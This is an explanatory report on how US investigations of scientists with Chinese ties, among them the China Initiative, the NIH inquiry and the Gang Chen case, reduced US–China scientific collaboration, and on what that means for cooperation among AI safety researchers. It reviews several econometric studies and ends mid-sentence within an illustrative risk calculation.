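# Political suspicion as a barrier to cooperation among AI safety researchers in the United States and China

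## Who investigated scientists with ties to China, and why does it matter for AI safety?

In 2018 the United States government began investigating scientists in America who had professional ties to China. The Justice Department prosecuted some of them under a programme called the China Initiative. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, wrote to universities about many more. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, and well over a hundred scientists resigned or lost their jobs after NIH inquiries. Hardly any were accused of spying. Most had failed, or allegedly failed, to report a Chinese grant, post or payment.

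The best-known cases concerned chemistry, engineering and medicine. AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, is a younger field, and how the investigations affected it can so far only be inferred. The question matters because the United States and China resumed official talks on AI risk in 2026, while the rules on research contact between them were growing stricter. Any agreement from those talks will need scientists on both sides who can work together openly without putting themselves at risk.

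Political suspicion means treating a scientist's foreign ties or origin as a sign of possible disloyalty, whether or not there is evidence of wrongdoing. An official who starts to worry about a scientist after seeing a Chinese birthplace on the file is acting on political suspicion. Research security is the set of rules and checks meant to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining or steering research, such as a university's requirement that all professors list their foreign contracts. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, and a scientist under inquiry often cannot tell which one is behind it. Inquiries can also have a chilling effect, meaning that other scientists give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or blame.

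### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018, a few months after the US Trade Representative and a White House office had each issued findings against China's methods of acquiring foreign technology. The programme set priorities for prosecutors but created no new offences. The Department of Justice fact sheet lists ten goals, mostly about companies, lobbying and investment. One was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for people, such as university researchers, whom China was co-opting into passing on technology. The initiative's working group included five US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. One was Andrew Lelling of Massachusetts, whose office later charged Gang Chen.

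The Department of Justice's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the programme's second year, explains why the department pursued academics. Prosecutors thought that universities' tradition of openness made them easy to exploit. Chinese government talent programmes, of which the Thousand Talents Program is the best known, may offer scientists abroad generous pay, titles and custom-built laboratories. In return, recruits generally sign a contract to publish in the Chinese sponsor's name, let the sponsor claim the intellectual property, and bring in other recruits. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the department, conceded that membership is not in itself illegal and that the research may not count as a trade secret. The offence therefore had to be concealing the contract, which the department argued left the university and the funding agency unable to check for conflicts of interest.

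That argument has some force. Allison Lerner, then inspector general of the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research outside medicine, made a version of it to Congress in October 2021. She said that a failure to disclose was more than a paperwork error, because agencies award money competitively and hidden contracts distort the competition (The Daily Northwestern, 2025). But the argument also meant that a programme against economic espionage spent much of its effort in universities on disclosure forms. In its second year, prosecutors charged ten academics with crimes such as fraud, false statements, tax offences and smuggling. Five cases in the first two years involved economic espionage itself, the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Rowe, who studied the academic prosecutions for the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that no professor faced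 that charge.

Thomas (2022), in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, followed the cases up to January 2022, by which time prosecutors had convicted only one academic at trial. A jury took less than three hours to find that Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had lied about joining a Chinese talent programme and had not reported the income. Simon Ang, formerly of the University of Arkansas, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about Chinese patents, and prosecutors dropped the fraud charges in exchange. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a minor Chinese affiliation to get round a rule against NASA funding entities in China. The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang immediately after his arrest, but prosecutors later dropped the case. Wang's lawyer maintained that Wang had told NIH about his Chinese affiliation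 all along.

A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas in April 2022 on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions within months, and an appeals court reversed the remaining one in July 2024, as ABC News reported in *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*. Reuters reported in *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction* that the appeals court voted two to one, and that about two dozen academics had been charged under the China Initiative.

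Accounts of how often the prosecutions succeeded differ. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and at least 150 defendants by December 2021, and found that about three quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction. Rowe wrote that almost all the professors had been convicted of a crime. The magazine counted cases across the whole programme, not only those against professors, and several were still open at the time. Even so, "almost all" is hard to reconcile with the cases of Chen, Hu and Wang, who were never convicted, and Tao, who has had no standing conviction since 2024. Some of the accused academics did lie about money or affiliations, others had done nothing criminal, and prosecutors did not charge any professor with economic espionage.

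Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors. But he objected to grouping cases under one country's name, which had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or looked differently on people with Chinese family ties. He had also heard from scientists that the grant prosecutions were creating a chilling atmosphere. In future his division would supervise academic cases itself and consider the evidence of intent, whether an omission was material (whether it could have affected the decision to fund), and the link to national or economic security. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form would have a good argument against prosecution.

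Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter to Olsen five days later, writing that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The figure is serious, but it is weak evidence about professors, because none of them faced that charge. Members of Congress have since tried to bring the programme back. The House voted in September 2024 for a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, and a Senate report on the 2026 spending bill called for restoring the original.

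Investigations of individuals continued regardless. The Daily Northwestern reports that in March 2025 federal agents searched two homes associated with Xiaofeng Wang, a cybersecurity professor at Indiana University, and the university fired him and his wife.

### The case of Gang Chen

Gang Chen is a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how heat moves through materials. His parents were mathematics teachers whom the Chinese authorities sent to teach on farms during the Cultural Revolution. He moved to the United States at 25 and became a citizen in 2000. In a *New York Times* interview that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *‘In the end, you’re treated like a spy,’ says MIT scientist*, Chen recalled that by 2019 he was following the arrests of other scientists from a distance. He dropped the idea of a sabbatical in China because it might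 make him a target, but he was otherwise not much worried because he believed he had done nothing wrong.

In January 2020, officers held him for two or three hours at Boston's airport on his way back from China, Egypt and Morocco. He answered their questions until they asked for the passwords to his devices. At 6:30 a.m. on 14 January 2021, 10 to 20 federal agents came to his door, woke his wife and daughter, and led him away in handcuffs.

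A grand jury indicted Gang Chen, an MIT professor, on two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement on a tax return. In *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts alleged that Chen had held advisory posts for Chinese bodies and hidden them from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant. It also alleged that he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. At a press conference, officials described him as loyal to China. Chen's lawyers asked the court for sanctions over the publicity. Prosecutors replied in the Department of Justice's *Government's Opposition to Defendant Gang Chen's Motion for Sanctions* that their remarks had accurately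 summarised or repeated the allegations in the complaint.

In *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen*, MIT's president, Reif (2021), explained that the university in Shenzhen had agreed in 2018 to pay $25 million over five years to MIT, not to Chen. Of this, $19 million was for joint research and teaching, and the rest was a gift towards building renovation and a fellowship. About half had arrived, and it supported a number of people in Chen's department. In the MIT Faculty Newsletter's *Letter to Reif in support of Gang Chen* (2021), Chen's colleagues wrote that the activities he had left off his grant application were a routine part of the job which they did not all report either, and that this made the case "a complaint against all of us".

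MIT found Chen a lawyer and publicly supported him. It also put him on paid leave, which barred him from entering the campus or speaking to MIT employees. His five or six research projects faltered, and his 15 postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups. In September 2021 prosecutors suggested a deal in which they would drop the charges if Chen acknowledged some ties to China, none of them unlawful. His lawyer, Robert Fisher, pointed out that many people would consider that a win. Chen turned it down because he thought it would leave doubts about his innocence and feared that prosecutors would want him to talk about his colleagues.

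Thomas reports that Department of Energy officials told the prosecutors that Chen had not been required to list the activities on his 2017 application, and that listing them would not have changed the funding decision. On 20 January 2022, a year after the arrest, Rachael Rollins, the new US Attorney for Massachusetts, dropped all the charges. Rollins (2022) said in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* that her office could no longer prove its case because of new information about whether the omissions were material.

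Chen went back to his laboratory the next day, and colleagues invited him to join their funded projects, but he declined. In 2025 he told The Daily Northwestern that he had changed his line of research and stopped applying for federal money because it was "not worth the risk". He also recalled a Chinese colleague who still expected to be next more than two years after the dismissal.

### The inquiry by the National Institutes of Health

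Many more scientists had to deal with NIH than with a prosecutor. In August 2018, NIH began comparing scientists' grant documents with their published papers, and it also took tips from the FBI. When something did not match, NIH contacted the scientist's university, which had to investigate its own employee. The process did not involve a court, but a university that depends on NIH grants has good reason to take such a letter seriously.

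An early count in The Scientist's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* was about 180 letters, sent to more than 60 institutions. The most often quoted figures come from a June 2020 presentation by Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's outside research grants. *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) reported his figures of 189 scientists at 87 institutions, of whom 54 had resigned or been fired. Those numbers were right at the time but are now far too low. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) updates the count to 12 June 2026 but gives no new total for institutions.

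| | June 2020 (Mervis) | June 2026 (Valdez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists about whom NIH had contacted an institution | 189 | 273 |
| Scientists who resigned or lost their jobs | 54 (29%) | 122 (45%) |
| Undisclosed foreign grant | 70% | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent programme award | 54% | 51% |
| China as the country of concern | 93% | 89% |

The share of scientists who left their jobs has risen by half since 2020, presumably because many reviews were still open then. New cases peaked in 2019. Most of the cases that began with the FBI (42 of 53) date from 2018 and 2019, while most of those that began with a disclosure to NIH by the scientist or institution concerned (65 of 85) came in 2020 or later.

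Defenders of the inquiry can point out that NIH found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent or company stake, in 236 of the 273 cases, and no violation at all in only ten. This suggests the inquiry had some basis. However, NIH reached these findings under its own definition, and they record omissions. They do not show that secrets left the country or that a scientist meant to deceive. Courts convicted three of the scientists, and about forty people left their jobs for each conviction. One of the three was Lieber, who is therefore counted in both the NIH and China Initiative totals.

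Randy Katz, then outgoing vice chancellor for research at the University of California, Berkeley, told lawmakers in 2021 that the funding agencies were seeking to punish researchers without adequate due process. He described a researcher he had concluded was innocent, who still agreed to stop applying for funding for a while to avoid displeasing the agency. The rules had also long been poorly enforced. Mazzocco and Mei (2022) suggest in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* that this and weak institutional oversight may have contributed to the misreporting, at a time when scientists in some fields were under pressure to collaborate more with foreign colleagues.

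NSF ran a smaller effort. By autumn 2021, its inspector general's investigations had led to 24 suspended grants and 16 terminated ones, and research security made up more than 60 percent of the caseload of a 20-person office. Some scientists who came under scrutiny in these years ended up in China. Tang (2023), in *U.S., China tensions hurting academic ties, research*, describes the case of Fu Xiangdong, who was studying Parkinson's disease at a university in California. Fu resigned after his collaboration with a Chinese university drew attention, and now does research at a university in China.

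### What AI safety researchers do together

Much of the everyday work in AI safety research resembles what Chen and the NIH grantees were doing. Researchers from different countries write papers together and meet at conferences. They also compare evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to judge its risks. Results can depend on details of the set-up, so two teams testing the same model for the same danger may disagree and need to talk to find out why. Researchers also help draft safety standards, which are agreed, written procedures or thresholds for building, testing or releasing AI systems.

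Some of the contact is diplomatic, through either official talks between governments (Track 1) or expert dialogues (Track 2), where scientists and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Participants in an expert dialogue cannot commit anyone to anything, so they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without instructions. They are also more exposed to suspicion, because they cannot show that they were under orders to meet their Chinese counterparts, as a diplomat can. A professor may have only an invitation to show, and someone in China may have paid for the plane ticket.

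The history of the NIH and the China Initiative is an imperfect guide to AI. The outlook for AI is worse in one respect, because much AI safety knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains hints about how to build one, so a security official has better grounds for concern than with most research on heat or Parkinson's disease. On the other hand, NIH could end careers because it controlled the grants, and many AI safety researchers work at companies or charities and hold no federal grant. How much that protects them is uncertain, since their employers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

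### Four channels

Political suspicion can interfere with scientific work through four channels, which differ in who does the stopping.

The state can prohibit contact outright by law. In 2018, the US government cut the visas of Chinese students in certain high-tech subjects from five years to one, according to *US–China Geopolitical Tensions* (Li and Lee, 2022). Two years later, Proclamation 10043 barred Chinese students and scholars with military ties from entering the country. Such rules apply to people regardless of what they have done, but scientists can at least read them in advance. Mazzocco and Mei note that China's government also has measures that hamper exchanges.

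Individuals are investigated case by case, through a search, a charge or a letter from a funder. Chen's experience shows that much of the damage comes before any verdict and that winning the case does not undo it.

Institutional over-compliance is the habit of forbidding more than the law requires, to be safe. In interviews that Mazzocco and Mei quote, one scientist said that university administrators left requests to travel to China unprocessed, even though the work had no bearing on national security. The administrators' caution is understandable, because they get little credit for a successful trip and a great deal of trouble from a bad one.

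Some scientists have limited their international work without being told to. When the American Physical Society surveyed its members in 2021, nearly a fifth of respondents had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research security policies. More than three quarters of that group said they had done so of their own accord, and almost half said someone had directed them to, so some reported both. A few physicists had stopped writing recommendation letters for graduating students who were applying for posts in China. This self-restraint is hard to measure because declined invitations aren't recorded, so researchers have had to estimate it by comparing what scientists published before and after 2018.

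## How much did the investigations reduce scientific collaboration?

After the NIH inquiry began, American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China saw their publications fall by about 2 percent and their citations by 10 percent, relative to scientists whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors saw their citations fall by about 6 percent, and Chinese students became less likely to do a doctorate in the United States. Hardly any of these people had been accused of anything. Even if all 273 scientists in the NIH count belonged to the American group of about 35,000, they would make up less than 1 percent of it.

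It is much harder to say how much of this the investigations caused, because they coincided with a trade war, new visa rules, a pandemic and the rapid growth of Chinese science.

### Comparing two changes

Because much else changed after 2018, most of the studies use difference-in-differences rather than simply counting papers before and after. This method estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose that scientists with Chinese co-authors averaged ten papers a year before the investigations and eight afterwards, while scientists with German co-authors went from ten to nine. The estimated effect is a loss of one paper a year, assuming that the first group's output would also have fallen by one without the investigations.

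With many scientists and many years, researchers get the same kind of figure from a regression. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used this one:

Yᵢₜ = β (Tiesᵢ × Postₜ) + αᵢ + ξₜ + Xᵢξₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the logarithm of scientist i's output in year t, so β is roughly a percentage change. Ties is 1 for a scientist who had co-authors in China and 0 for one whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. Post is 1 from 2019 on and 0 before. The term α gives each scientist a personal baseline, which accounts for some people always publishing more than others. The term ξ gives each year its own level, which removes whatever affected everyone alike. X contains traits such as earlier output, whose influence may vary by year, and ε is the remainder. Because Ties × Post equals 1 only for scientists with Chinese co-authors after 2018, β measures the extra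 change in that group's output relative to the other group's.

The papers that scientists with Chinese co-authors published in an average year from 2015 to 2018 had collected 384 citations, while those from an average year between 2019 and 2021 had collected only 147. Most of this drop arises because newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so a comparison group is necessary. That group's citations fell from 114 to 48. The later figure was therefore 38 percent of the earlier one for scientists with Chinese co-authors and 42 percent for the comparison group. Ties to China could explain at most the gap between the two groups, which is about 9 percent in relative terms.

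The method is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the investigations, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but a second event could still have affected only one group after 2018.

### American life scientists

Jia and colleagues chose the life sciences because NIH funds them. They used PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, to identify scientists in the United States who had led at least two papers between 2010 and 2014. Of these, 35,140 had published with someone at a Chinese institution in those years. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had published with partners in other foreign countries and had no Chinese co-author up to 2018. The researchers tracked both groups' publications from 2015 to 2021. They counted 2019 as the first affected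 year because NIH had written to universities in August 2018 and papers take time to appear.

Relative to the comparison group, the group with Chinese ties published 2.1 percent fewer PubMed papers, and citations to those papers fell by 10.1 percent. The group published very slightly more papers outside PubMed, but citations to them fell by 5.7 percent. Across all papers, citations fell by 10.5 percent. Other foreign partners did not make up for the Chinese ones. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), papers with only American authors seem to have offset part of the drop in the number of papers.

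Citations may have fallen five times as much as papers because the work got worse. Several of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed had depended on laboratories and machines in China, or had found their best students and postdocs through partners there. Two had their NIH funding stopped for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Another possibility is that people became less willing to cite scientists with Chinese connections. Jia and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. Their result is therefore firm evidence that the work lost influence but weaker evidence that its quality fell, although they also found fewer "hit" papers, meaning papers with unusually many citations for their subfield.

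The losses were larger in fields where the NIH funded more of the research, such as biochemistry and medical microbiology. A field one standard deviation above the average in NIH funding lost a further 2.7 percentage points of citations. The losses were larger still in fields where papers with Chinese co-authors were common, such as materials engineering and nanotechnology. A field one standard deviation above the average in collaboration with China lost a further 6 points. The second pattern is more relevant to AI, since few AI researchers depend on NIH funding.

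Universities where the press reported an investigation did no worse than the rest. Scientists with Asian surnames lost about as many citations overall as their colleagues with the same Chinese ties, but their citations fell more steeply than their colleagues' on papers with NIH or Chinese funding.

The main weakness is that the two groups differed considerably from the start. Scientists with Chinese co-authors published about twice as many papers as the comparison scientists (5.9 a year against 3.0) and received more than three times as many citations. Without adjustment, the estimated loss of PubMed citations is about 19 percent. It drops to about 10 percent after adjusting for four background traits covering earlier output and ethnicity, and stays there when the researchers give more weight to the comparison scientists who most resemble the affected ones. The agreement between the two methods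 is encouraging, but since adjustment roughly halved the estimate, accounting for other, unmeasured traits could change it again.

### Chinese scientists who had American co-authors

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied the same disruption among researchers in China. They used Scopus, a database of journal articles in all fields, and left out the social sciences. Their affected group was 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. The comparison group was 17,858 researchers in China who had relied heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. This comparison is cleaner than the American one because both groups worked in the same country and had published at a similar rate.

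The affected researchers published slightly fewer papers after 2018, a drop of about 0.07 a year from an average of 3. Quality fell more, with citations down about 6 percent and papers in the most cited 5 percent of journals down about 9 percent.

Aghion and colleagues also found that the affected researchers' chance of publishing with a new American co-author in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points, from 24 percent. Long-standing American partnerships became slightly more common. The researchers' overall chance of finding a new co-author of any nationality did not change, so they replaced the Americans they lost, but the replacements were weaker on average as measured by the H-index. A scientist's H-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. The average H-index of the affected group's co-authors fell by 0.4 from about 15, and the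 gap had not closed by 2021.

Scientists in the top third by earlier citations lost the most, about 16 citations a year, or 13 percent, compared with 6 percent in the middle third. The effect also depended on the American partners' role. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed on a paper is the senior scientist who provided the direction and funding. Chinese researchers whose American partners had usually been last authors published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals, while those whose partners had usually been in the middle of the author list had no measurable decline.

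Aghion and colleagues tested whether the two groups had already been drifting apart before the shock. They found evidence of this for total citations, their headline measure (p = 0.006), and for the 23 percent figure. They found no such evidence for top-journal papers as a whole, for the quality of co-authors, or for citations when they analysed each third of the sample separately. The 9 percent loss in top journals is therefore safer to quote than the 6 percent loss in citations.

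A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to how Li and Wang chose their groups. A Chinese scientist who had worked with both Americans and Europeans counted as affected, while the comparison group excluded anyone who had ever worked with Americans. The scientists who collaborated most widely therefore all ended up in the affected group. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the study by Jia and colleagues, whose affected group could include people with collaborators all over the world and whose comparison group excluded anyone with a collaborator in China. This probably explains much of the imbalance in their data.

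The estimates for China as a whole need more caution. The losses in the sample add up to 355 top-journal papers a year, about 1 percent of China's output of such papers in 2017. But the sample covers only some of the researchers who had American partners, so Aghion and colleagues also made a rough calculation for everyone. In their sample, the total loss of top-journal papers was four times as large as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest. Losing one American from a team of four reduced output by about a whole paper rather than a quarter of one. Applying that ratio to the entire fall in American co-authorship gave a loss of 20 percent, with China publishing 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 when it might have published 72,000. This assumes that the researchers who depended least on American partners suffered in the same proportion as those who depended most, and that the whole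 fall was due to American policy. Both assumptions push the estimate up. The true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 20 percent.

### Students, citations and scientists of Chinese descent

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines parts of the scientific relationship that are less visible than joint papers, namely who moved to the United States and who read whose work, with data through the end of 2019. It dates the start of the trouble to 2016, when hostility to China rose during the presidential campaign, rather than to the investigations of 2018.

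To study the effect on students, Flynn and colleagues used about 129,000 CVs posted on ORCID, a public register of researchers, by people who entered science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. They used an algorithm to infer from names who was ethnically Chinese, and compared those students with everyone else. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol at an American university, a fall of 15 percent relative to the average. The drop was 5.7 points among those from top-ranked universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The researchers estimate that about 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. Ethnically Chinese students who did earn an American degree became about 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

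To track the flow of ideas, the researchers compared how often teams in China cited American and British papers. Relative to the British share, the American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points after 2016, about 6.5 percent of its usual level. The drop was more than twice as large in percentage points for recent papers at the top of their fields. Relative to British teams, American teams kept citing Chinese work about as often as before.

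This complicates the result for American life scientists. If Chinese readers were turning away from American papers, then scientists with Chinese co-authors, who presumably had more Chinese readers than most, would have lost citations even if their work was as good as ever. This may explain some of the 10 percent loss. The problem is smaller for the Chinese scientists, because Aghion and colleagues sorted citations by origin and found that those from within China also fell.

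Flynn and colleagues also compared scientists in the United States by descent. After 2016, ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8 percent fewer papers than matched colleagues and were about 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. The decline was just as large among those with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses. That fits surveys in which many scientists of Chinese descent reported fear, but it doesn't fit easily with the data on life scientists. Among life scientists without Chinese co-authors, Asian scientists' citations rose about 9 percent after 2018 relative to those of non-Asian scientists. Both results may be right, because "Asian" is a much broader category than "ethnically Chinese", and the life scientists were all well established by 2014, whereas Flynn and colleagues' larger sample included beginners.

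A second apparent conflict is easier to resolve. Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss of output among researchers in China who had relied on American science, while Aghion and colleagues found losses. Their estimates for the number of papers are compatible. Flynn and colleagues estimated a fall of 2.4 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Aghion and colleagues estimated a fall of about the same size. They disagree about the quality of the papers. Flynn and colleagues had data only to 2019 and sorted researchers by whom they cited, while Aghion and colleagues had data to 2021 and sorted them by whom they worked with. Losing a co-author probably does more harm than losing touch with a literature, and that harm probably takes a few years to show.

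The ORCID sample is not representative, because people choose whether to post a CV and those who do tend to publish more. Names are also an imperfect guide to ethnicity. The researchers calculate that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States would have published 92,197 more papers without the tensions, but they treat every paper as if it had a single author and acknowledge that the figure may be too high.

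### Who replaced the American partners

Geng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions*, applied difference-in-differences to 29 leading countries in innovation between 2016 and 2022. They found that collaboration between the United States and China suffered significantly after the China Initiative began, in engineering, the natural sciences, and also medicine and health sciences, which have no clear link to national security. Meanwhile, collaboration within China and between China and non-Western countries grew rapidly.

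These national totals don't establish that domestic and non-Western partners replaced American ones. Chinese science was expanding so quickly that most kinds of collaboration would have grown anyway, and the researchers who lost American partners may not be the ones who gained partners elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues, who could follow individual researchers, rejected the idea that those affected had turned to all-Chinese teams to make up for lost American partnerships. They suspect that Europe gained the most.

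Geng and colleagues also found that the China Initiative disrupted China's work with some other advanced economies. If some of those were European, the initiative also did a little harm to the researchers with European partners, whom Aghion and colleagues used as their unaffected comparison group. Their estimate of the harm to researchers with American partners would then be too low.

### Joint papers across all sciences

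National totals have also fallen. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks research in critical technologies, reports in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that joint technical research between the two countries grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and has declined since. The United States is still China's largest research partner, but Chinese researchers have strengthened their links with other countries, including Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

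Aghion and colleagues give shares for all the fields they cover. They split each paper among its authors, so one American on a team of four counts as a quarter of a paper.

| Share of Chinese authors' output from joint work | US partners, 2017 | US partners, 2021 | European partners, 2017 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Citations | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Papers in top journals | 12% | 7% | 6% |

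In four years the American share of papers fell by almost a third, and the American shares of citations and top-journal papers fell by about 40 percent. China's total output was rising, so the American share could have fallen even if the number of joint papers did not. But the European share stayed level as output rose, so the growth of Chinese science cannot fully explain the American decline.

More researchers in China than in the United States were exposed to a loss of collaboration. In 2018, about 146,000 researchers in China had some collaboration with Americans, while about 99,000 researchers in the United States had some with China. American science has not obviously gained from the separation. Research Information's *China "reshaping global research networks"* describes a report by the analytics company Clarivate, which found that American research output and the country's share of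 global collaboration were both declining while China's partnerships were increasing.

### Could something else explain the decline?

Each design copes with some rival explanations and is helpless against others.

| Does the design deal with it? | Jia and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues | Flynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US visa rules | No | No | Partly |
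| Chinese policy changes | Partly | Largely | Partly |
| Growth of Chinese science | Partly | Largely | Largely |
| Trade war and hostile rhetoric | No | No | No |

The pandemic, the most obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for what Flynn and colleagues found, because their data end before it. In the study of American life scientists, the loss of citations was already significant in 2019, and leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference. Still, two of the three years after the investigations began were pandemic years. If China's pandemic restrictions disrupted joint work more than other countries' did, they may explain part of the 10 percent loss, because only one of the groups had Chinese partners. This is less of a problem for Aghion and colleagues, because both groups they compared were in China. But they still have to assume that the pandemic disrupted American and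 European partners equally, and they note that it may have encouraged US–China collaboration in the life sciences.

It is harder to rule out visa rules as an explanation. Scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had lost access to Chinese students and collaborators, and shorter visas would have that effect with or without an investigation. Aghion and colleagues do not try to separate the two. They use "China Initiative" to stand for all the restrictions on US–China research that the Trump administration introduced in 2018, including the NIH inquiry. Flynn and colleagues have better evidence on the role of visas. They cite data showing that refusals of student visas to Chinese applicants did not jump in 2016, when the decline in students began. They also obtained application records from two universities, one in a Republican-leaning state and one in a Democratic-leaning state. Relative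 to other applicants, Chinese applications to doctoral programmes fell by about a third at the first and did not fall at the second. Two universities are a very small sample, but visa refusals cannot be the direct cause of that fall, because people apply to a programme before they apply for a visa.

In March 2020 the Chinese government also stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. That would have made Chinese scientists less eager to work with Americans, and Jia and colleagues cannot rule it out as an explanation for the later years. The change is a smaller problem for Aghion and colleagues, because it should have affected Chinese scientists with American and European partners about equally. Flynn and colleagues found no rise in ethnically Chinese students enrolling at Chinese universities, which suggests that China's talent programmes were not keeping more students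 at home.

The growth of Chinese science, which could have made American partners less necessary, was gradual and does not easily explain a sharp turn in one year. Two of the studies also control for it directly, one by comparing Chinese scientists with other Chinese scientists and the other by comparing Chinese citations of American papers with Chinese citations of British ones. Stronger Chinese science ought to have reduced the need for European and British partners too. These comparisons do not rule out a deliberate effort by China to depend less on the United States in particular. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a report from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists China's determination to rely less on foreign partners for key technologies among the causes of the decline, along with American fears of espionage.

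It is unclear whether the investigations or the wider hostility between the United States and China caused the damage. The strongest evidence that the investigations caused it is timing. The life scientists with Chinese co-authors kept pace with the others until 2018 and fell behind in 2019, and they fell furthest in fields where NIH money and Chinese partners were most common. But the trade war also began in 2018, and fields with many Chinese partnerships are exposed to every kind of tension between the two countries.

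The comparison between universities might have separated the effect of the investigations from that of the general climate, but it showed no difference. News of the investigations may have frightened scientists everywhere, or the investigations may have mattered less than the general climate. The comparison may also have been too crude, because NIH had contacted many universities without the press finding out, and these would have been counted as unaffected. The data are not sufficient to tell which explanation is right.

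The research on students and scientists of Chinese descent suggests that the general political climate drove the declines it found. Those declines began in 2016, two years before either the China Initiative or the NIH inquiry, so the investigations cannot have started them, though they may have made them worse. American policy and rhetoric together probably caused much of the loss, since three different comparisons support this and no single alternative explanation accounts for all of them. How much the investigations alone contributed is unknown. If the general climate did most of the harm, ending the prosecutions will not undo it.

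These figures also measure only the harm from the investigations, not the benefits. If an investigation stopped a laboratory from passing useful technology to the Chinese military, that benefit might have outweighed the lost citations, but none of the studies could detect it. In *Science Without Borders?*, a review of research on international science, Ganguli and MacGarvie (2026) point out that economists know much more about the economic and health benefits of science than about how openness or restriction affects national security.

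## Why do scientists who were never accused withdraw?

In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 45 percent said they were avoiding federal grants. Most of this group feared getting into trouble over a mistake on a form. Few of the 1,304 can have been under investigation, since NIH and prosecutors pursued only a few hundred scientists nationwide. Those who withdrew without being investigated did so mainly because an inquiry could end a career, while giving up one grant or one Chinese partner usually did much less damage. Many also doubted that following the rules would protect them.

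### Why one joint paper may not seem worth the risk

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists alongside their study of American life scientists, which revealed reasoning that publication data could not. The interviewees worked in eight fields at five institutions. All but two were senior, and about half were of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some pointed out that they could lawfully combine a federal grant with a Chinese partner, but thought it risky because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They also had to keep checking with university administrators because the rules kept changing. They felt they had to choose between American funding and their Chinese colleagues. The few who felt largely unaffected were not of Chinese heritage. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning was.

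A scientist can reason this way without thinking an inquiry likely. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a professor values the rest of her career at 100 points. One more paper with a colleague in Shanghai would add half a point, and an inquiry that closed her laboratory would cost her 80. She should decline the paper if

p × L > g

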